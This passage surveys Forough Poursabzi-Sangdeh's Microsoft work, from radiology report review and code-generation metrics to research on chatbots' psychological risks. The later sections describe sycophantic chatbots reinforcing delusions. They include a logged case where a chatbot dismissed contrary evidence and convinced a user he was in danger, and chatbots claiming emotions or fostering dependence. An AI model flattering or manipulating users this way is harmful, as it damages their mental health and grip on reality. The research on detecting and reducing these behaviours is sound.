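Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a later case of human review, involving a tool that drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. After a sensitive uses review, the product team made the tool inactive by default and required a radiologist to approve each draft before it could enter a patient's record. By the end of a public trial, radiologists were accepting half the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits. High acceptance could mean that the drafts were good, or that busy radiologists were not reading them closely. The team also had practising radiologists evaluate the tool's accuracy separately, which is better evidence of its quality.

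According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the programme has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, over 450 of them in the year to June 2026. Poursabzi-Sangdeh writes on her page that at Aether she worked closely with the Office of Responsible AI on sensitive uses and helped internal teams put responsible AI into practice. She names no cases there, so there is no basis for crediting her with any of the decisions described above.

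### What programmers value in generated code

Poursabzi-Sangdeh continued to do research while at Aether. She studied early programming assistants with Victor Dibia, Adam Fourney, Gagan Bansal, Han Liu and Saleema Amershi in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, 2022). These assistants suggest code that a programmer can accept, edit or ignore. Developers mostly compared the models behind them by how often their code passed unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and check the results. But a programmer may still value a suggestion that fails the tests if it is quick to fix. In the paper's example, a model's code for counting even and odd numbers failed, but a programmer could fix it by adding a short instruction to take the absolute value.

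The group recruited 49 professional programmers at a large technology company and gave each of them twelve tasks from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, each with unit tests and a correct human-written solution. For each task, participants saw the correct solution beside code from one of five models (two versions of CodeGen and three of Codex). They first rated how far the two pieces of code did the same thing, without knowing which was the model's. After the interface identified the model's code, they rated how useful it would be as a starting point and how much effort it would take to correct. All ratings used five-point scales. The researchers excluded three people who had answered unusually fast and done worse than chance, which left 46 participants and ratings of 290 pieces of code.

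Ratings of value correlated strongly with ratings of effort (r = 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and slightly less strongly with perceived accuracy (r = 0.87). Of the 77 pieces of code that passed their tests, 75 scored at least 3, which meant "somewhat useful". But so did 90 of the 213 pieces that failed (42 per cent). A model's developers would miss these 90 if they counted only the code that passed.

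To give partial credit for code that was nearly right, the researchers measured its textual similarity to the correct solution:

edit similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

They then combined this with the test result, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0:

combined score = min(1, pass + edit similarity)

Suppose the correct solution is 100 characters long and a model's version is identical except that it omits "abs(" and ")", the five characters that take the absolute value. Its edit similarity is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. Because it fails the tests, its combined score is also 0.95, whereas the tests alone would give it 0. A failed attempt that needed 80 edits would score 0.20. Code that passes the tests always scores 1, however it is written, because resembling another solution wouldn't make it more correct.

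Edit similarity alone had a correlation of 0.48 with value, lower than that for passing the tests (the paper gives both 0.61 and 0.62). It also predicted effort less well than the tests did, even though it counts the changes needed. It compares code with a single solution, so a correct program that takes a different approach can score poorly. The combined score had the highest correlation with value, at 0.70, which the group reported as a 14 per cent improvement over the tests alone.

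The researchers chose many of the tasks because the tests and the similarity measure disagreed on them, so 42 per cent is not an estimate of how often failing code is useful in everyday work. Participants could also see the correct solution, which makes mistakes easier to find and repairs look easier than they would be in practice. They never edited the code, and their ratings of effort and value may be closely linked partly because the same person answered both questions in succession. The team devised the combined score after seeing the ratings and checked it against those same ratings, so the improvement might be smaller on new data. Dibia and colleagues called the combined score a first attempt and advised developers to keep the two measures separate when looking for the cause of a model's errors.

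Microsoft Research's *Advancing transparency* (2024) cites the study to support the broader point that a model's accuracy alone is not an adequate measure of a system that people use. Many coding systems now work as agents that carry out a task over many steps with other software tools. Microsoft's 2026 report describes methods for evaluating agents in general that examine both the final outcome and the individual steps, including whether the agent chose the right tools.

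## Research on the psychological risks of chatbots (2025 to 2026)

Poursabzi-Sangdeh's earlier experiments measured whether people made good decisions with a model's help. Her current research concerns how chatbots may affect the people who talk to them. Microsoft's page *Forough Poursabzi* lists her as a Principal Applied Scientist in the Office of the Chief Scientific Officer, though her personal site still shows an older title. Microsoft describes her recent work as identifying the psychological risks of AI and turning the research into guidance on policy and design. She appears to have made no public statements on AI regulation, long-term risk or alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

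### The project and its members

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and the co-founder of Aether, are members of the project described in Microsoft's *Psychological influences of AI*. The project studies how AI affects thinking, emotion, behaviour and well-being. Its topics include trust, dependency, attention, agency (people's capacity to act on their own choices) and the effects of designing AI to seem human. Other members include Mihaela Vorvoreanu, a former Purdue University academic who co-leads Aether's working group on psychological impacts; Jake Hofman, who worked on the apartment-price experiments; Haotian Li; and Richard Banks. An earlier member list also included Jina Suh, Alexandra Olteanu and Su Lin Blodgett.

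Suh is the last author of a study that Microsoft links to the project, though Poursabzi-Sangdeh is not an author. In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2025) surveyed 283 people who had experienced mental health problems and held workshops with experts who had also experienced them. The team used these accounts to draw up a taxonomy of 19 AI behaviours, 21 negative psychological impacts and 15 contexts, or individual users' circumstances. The contexts matter because the same behaviour can affect two people differently. For instance, a chatbot that praises someone for skipping lunch may not harm most users but may seriously harm one recovering from an eating disorder. The taxonomy is based on people's experiences and does not show how often these harms occur.

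Microsoft lists only Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Vorvoreanu on a second project, *Understanding our relationships with AI* (2025). In one study, they held in-depth interviews with people who had at some moment felt that an AI was "too real" or was aware of more than we know. They asked what led to the experience and how people made sense of it. The project also covers delusions associated with AI and ways to intervene. Microsoft lists no publications for the project, and the project description doesn't include the number of people interviewed or any findings.

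### The MIT seminar

Two MIT Media Lab announcements for an online seminar series on AI and human flourishing give a little more detail. The first, *Psychological Impacts of Conversational AI*, named Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vorvoreanu and Amy Heger, a social psychologist who works with Aether through a contractor. They were to present a study of how some people develop delusional beliefs about the nature of AI and recover from them, then suggest ways to design general-purpose chatbots that do less psychological harm. The lab postponed that talk.

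The second announcement, MIT Media Lab's *Psychological Influences of Conversational AI* (2026), gave a date of 6 August 2026 and added a fourth speaker, Ash Milton, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota who studies the experiences of technologically marginalised users. According to the new abstract, the talk would map the risks, present research directions for understanding, measuring and reducing them, and share insights from qualitative research into people's lived experience. The abstract no longer mentioned recovery, which the family of someone with such a delusion would probably most want to know about. The lab says it records every talk and links to the recording from the event's page, but that page has no recording and no confirmation that the talk took place.

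In July 2026, shortly before the scheduled date, Suh, Vorvoreanu, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and five others, including Horvitz and the psychologist James Pennebaker, released *Psychological influences of conversational AI*. Its subtitle refers to research and design directions for reducing harm and promoting well-being. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a later Microsoft study by Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, cites it to support the view that psychological effects arise from the interaction of the user's context, the impact on the user and the AI's behaviour, the same three parts as in the 2025 taxonomy. The seminar team does not appear to have published any Microsoft guidance so far.

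### Emotional entanglement and dependence

The second abstract lists four risks without defining them: emotional entanglement, unhealthy dependence, beliefs of AI sentience and delusional spirals. Emotional entanglement usually means becoming attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, so that losing it can hurt. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

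Attachment is not always harmful, so researchers need a way to tell when dependence becomes unhealthy. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, and overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. For example, a woman who tells a chatbot about every bad day at work relies on it, and this becomes overreliance if she stops calling her friends or can't decide whether to resign without asking it. Nguyen and colleagues say harm should be looked for separately, because someone can show these behaviours without being harmed.

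The team studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of the companion services Replika and Character.AI, excluding those that consisted only of role-played stories. Five annotators looked for 14 behaviours related to overreliance and found at least one in 63.2 per cent of the conversations, but in only 9.8 per cent of the users' messages. Harm to the user or the user's relationships was visible in 12 conversations (10.5 per cent). No single behaviour reliably accompanied harm, so the team recommended that companies respond to recurring combinations of behaviours rather than isolated ones.

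These percentages describe people who were willing to share their chats, and a transcript can't show that a friendship lapsed if no one mentioned it. Many of the chat histories were also too short to show dependence developing. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable timestamps, the median history covered a tenth of a day.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), a study that followed the same people over time, reports that high motivation to use AI and high emotional use were stronger warning signs of later problems than personal characteristics were. It found no strong evidence that particular types of people were vulnerable. Participants whom researchers in a previous study had told to use AI for social and emotional purposes did not stand out either. A company that monitored only hours of use, or tried to profile vulnerable users, could therefore miss people who are developing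 a problem. However, these warning signs may not be causes. Loneliness, for example, might lead people both to use chatbots for emotional purposes and to use them too much.

### Belief in AI sentience

Some users come to believe that a chatbot is conscious or has feelings. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) classifies these beliefs. Its most severe category is the bizarre delusion, in which the belief is combined with fantastical ideas about salvation or an all-knowing AI. One man offered to sacrifice himself if a chatbot called Eliza would save humanity from climate catastrophe. The Microsoft interviews with people who had found AI "too real" may be most useful for understanding milder cases, such as a person who wonders for an evening whether a chatbot understands her, because these people rarely come to the attention of doctors or journalists.

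*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gives figures for people who had already come to harm or worried someone else. The study draws on 185 reports, 95 from users themselves and 90 from other people. Belief in AI consciousness appeared in 57 reports (30.8 per cent) and delusions of some kind in 102 (55.1 per cent). The two groups of reports differed considerably:

| Feature | Users' own reports (95) | Reports by others (90) |
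|---|---|---|
| Belief in AI consciousness | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| Any delusion | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Compulsive use of the chatbot | 21.1% | 4.4% |

People who have lost insight into their condition are unlikely to report it, which may explain part of the gap. Relatives and friends may not see compulsive use in private. Research based only on interviews with users, or only on worried families, would give a skewed picture. These figures do not show how common such beliefs are among chatbot users in general, because people sent in reports when something had gone wrong.

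### Delusional spirals

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user becomes highly confident of an outlandish belief while the chatbot encourages it. The Human Line Project, which collects such cases, had documented almost 300 by early 2026, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). The paper also mentions links to at least 14 deaths.

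The most direct evidence comes from the chat logs of 19 people, which Moore, Mehta and colleagues at Stanford analysed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). One user discussing AI sentience showed the chatbot articles and acquaintances' accounts that contradicted the idea. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that he or she was in danger for having discovered something that others had worked to suppress. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) adds that such conversations led some people to take dangerous actions in the real world.

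The usual suspect is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. *Sycophantic Chatbots* uses a mathematical model to show that it could cause a spiral even in someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence. A simple calculation shows how. Suppose a man gives his new theory of physics a 10 per cent chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each reply offers a point in its favour that he would expect to hear twice as often if the theory were right as if it were wrong. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, his odds double every time:

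odds after n replies = (1/9) × 2ⁿ

After five replies, his odds are 32 to 9, a probability of 78 per cent. After ten, he is more than 99 per cent sure. His arithmetic is correct, but he has treated the points as a fair sample of the evidence when the chatbot has left out all the evidence against his belief. Each point could be true, which helps to explain why, in the model, forcing a sycophantic chatbot to be factual made spirals less common but did not eliminate them.

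A mathematical model can show that a mechanism is possible, but not that it explains the real cases. Some users may already have been becoming unwell before they used the chatbot. Testing different chatbots with the same user addresses part of this problem. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London invented a user with signs of delusion and simulated conversations between that user and five language models, as 404 Media reported. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026), they found that some models became more dangerous as the conversation grew longer while others became safer, so a short test could misjudge both. Because the safer models resisted the delusions, the researchers regard reinforcing them as a preventable failure. Since the user was simulated, the test measured the chatbots' behaviour but not its effect on people.

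Interviews can cover the people involved and what happened to them afterwards. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who said that they had lost touch with reality after heavy use of general-purpose chatbots. Their first report covers nine members of an online community for people with such experiences. The study is similar to the one that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues first planned to present at MIT. Its sample probably underrepresents people who never recovered or who still hold the belief, because they are unlikely to join such a community.

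### Evidence of benefit

Chatbots can also improve people's mood, and researchers have been able to test this in experiments. In *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*, Schöne, Salecha and colleagues pre-registered a study of four chatbots that led people through exercises from psychological research, such as savouring good experiences or expressing gratitude to a friend. According to an abstract for a 2026 psychology convention, the study had 2,936 participants, and all four chatbots improved mood, life satisfaction and sense of meaning and reduced anxiety compared with a neutral control. The convention's programme lists the talk as withdrawn, without giving a reason. Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, reports similar improvements from a separate study in *JAMA Network Open*.

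The benefits may not extend to loneliness. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness than talking to an AI chatbot* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which people who texted a randomly chosen peer every day became less lonely, while those who chatted with a highly supportive AI did not.

These results are compatible with the reports of harm. The four chatbots in the first study each followed a set exercise, whereas the people in the delusion reports had typically used a chatbot for about a year, in cases where the duration was known. Researchers can randomly assign people to a gratitude exercise but can't ethically try to induce delusions, so the evidence of benefit comes from stronger methods, though it is narrower in scope.

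### Detecting risky behaviour

Companies can't readily observe harm that builds up over months in a user's private life. In November 2026 Akpinar and colleagues proposed that companies instead monitor their chatbots' replies for eight behaviours that could lead to such harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh isn't an author, but Eugenia Kim worked on both this study and the July paper. In four of the behaviours, the chatbot claims to be like a person by saying it has consciousness, emotions, a body or a human life history. In the others, it encourages attachment by appealing to its own needs, presents itself as a substitute for human relationships, promises to agree whatever happens, or helps to violate someone else's privacy.

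The best detector uses a simple classifier to screen every reply and a language model to judge the suspicious ones, flagging a reply only if both agree. Averaged over the eight behaviours, 86 per cent of its flags on human-labelled replies were correct, and it found 76 per cent of the true cases. It was weakest on claims of emotion. A single annotator supplied all the human labels, and most of the training data was synthetic.

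The team then ran the detector on real conversations. It flagged 14.9 per cent of replies in chats from the Stanford group's delusion research, compared with 1.5 per cent in a broad sample of ordinary chats. The 1.5 per cent figure is doubtful, because the detector should flag a reply only if the language model also flags it, and the paper reports that the model on its own flagged only 0.4 per cent of the ordinary replies.

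In the delusion chats, the behaviours also came in runs. Akpinar and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

lift = P(behaviour in the next reply | behaviour in this reply) / P(behaviour in any reply)

A lift of 1 would mean that a behaviour was no more or less likely straight after an earlier instance. For encouraging attachment, the lift was about 7.3. If that behaviour occurred in 2 per cent of all replies, it would occur in nearly 15 per cent of replies straight after another instance. The lift would also be high if a few conversations were full of such replies and the rest had none, so it doesn't prove that one leads to the next. The team had no data on what happened to the users, and left it to future work to find out which patterns in a chatbot's replies predict harm to them.
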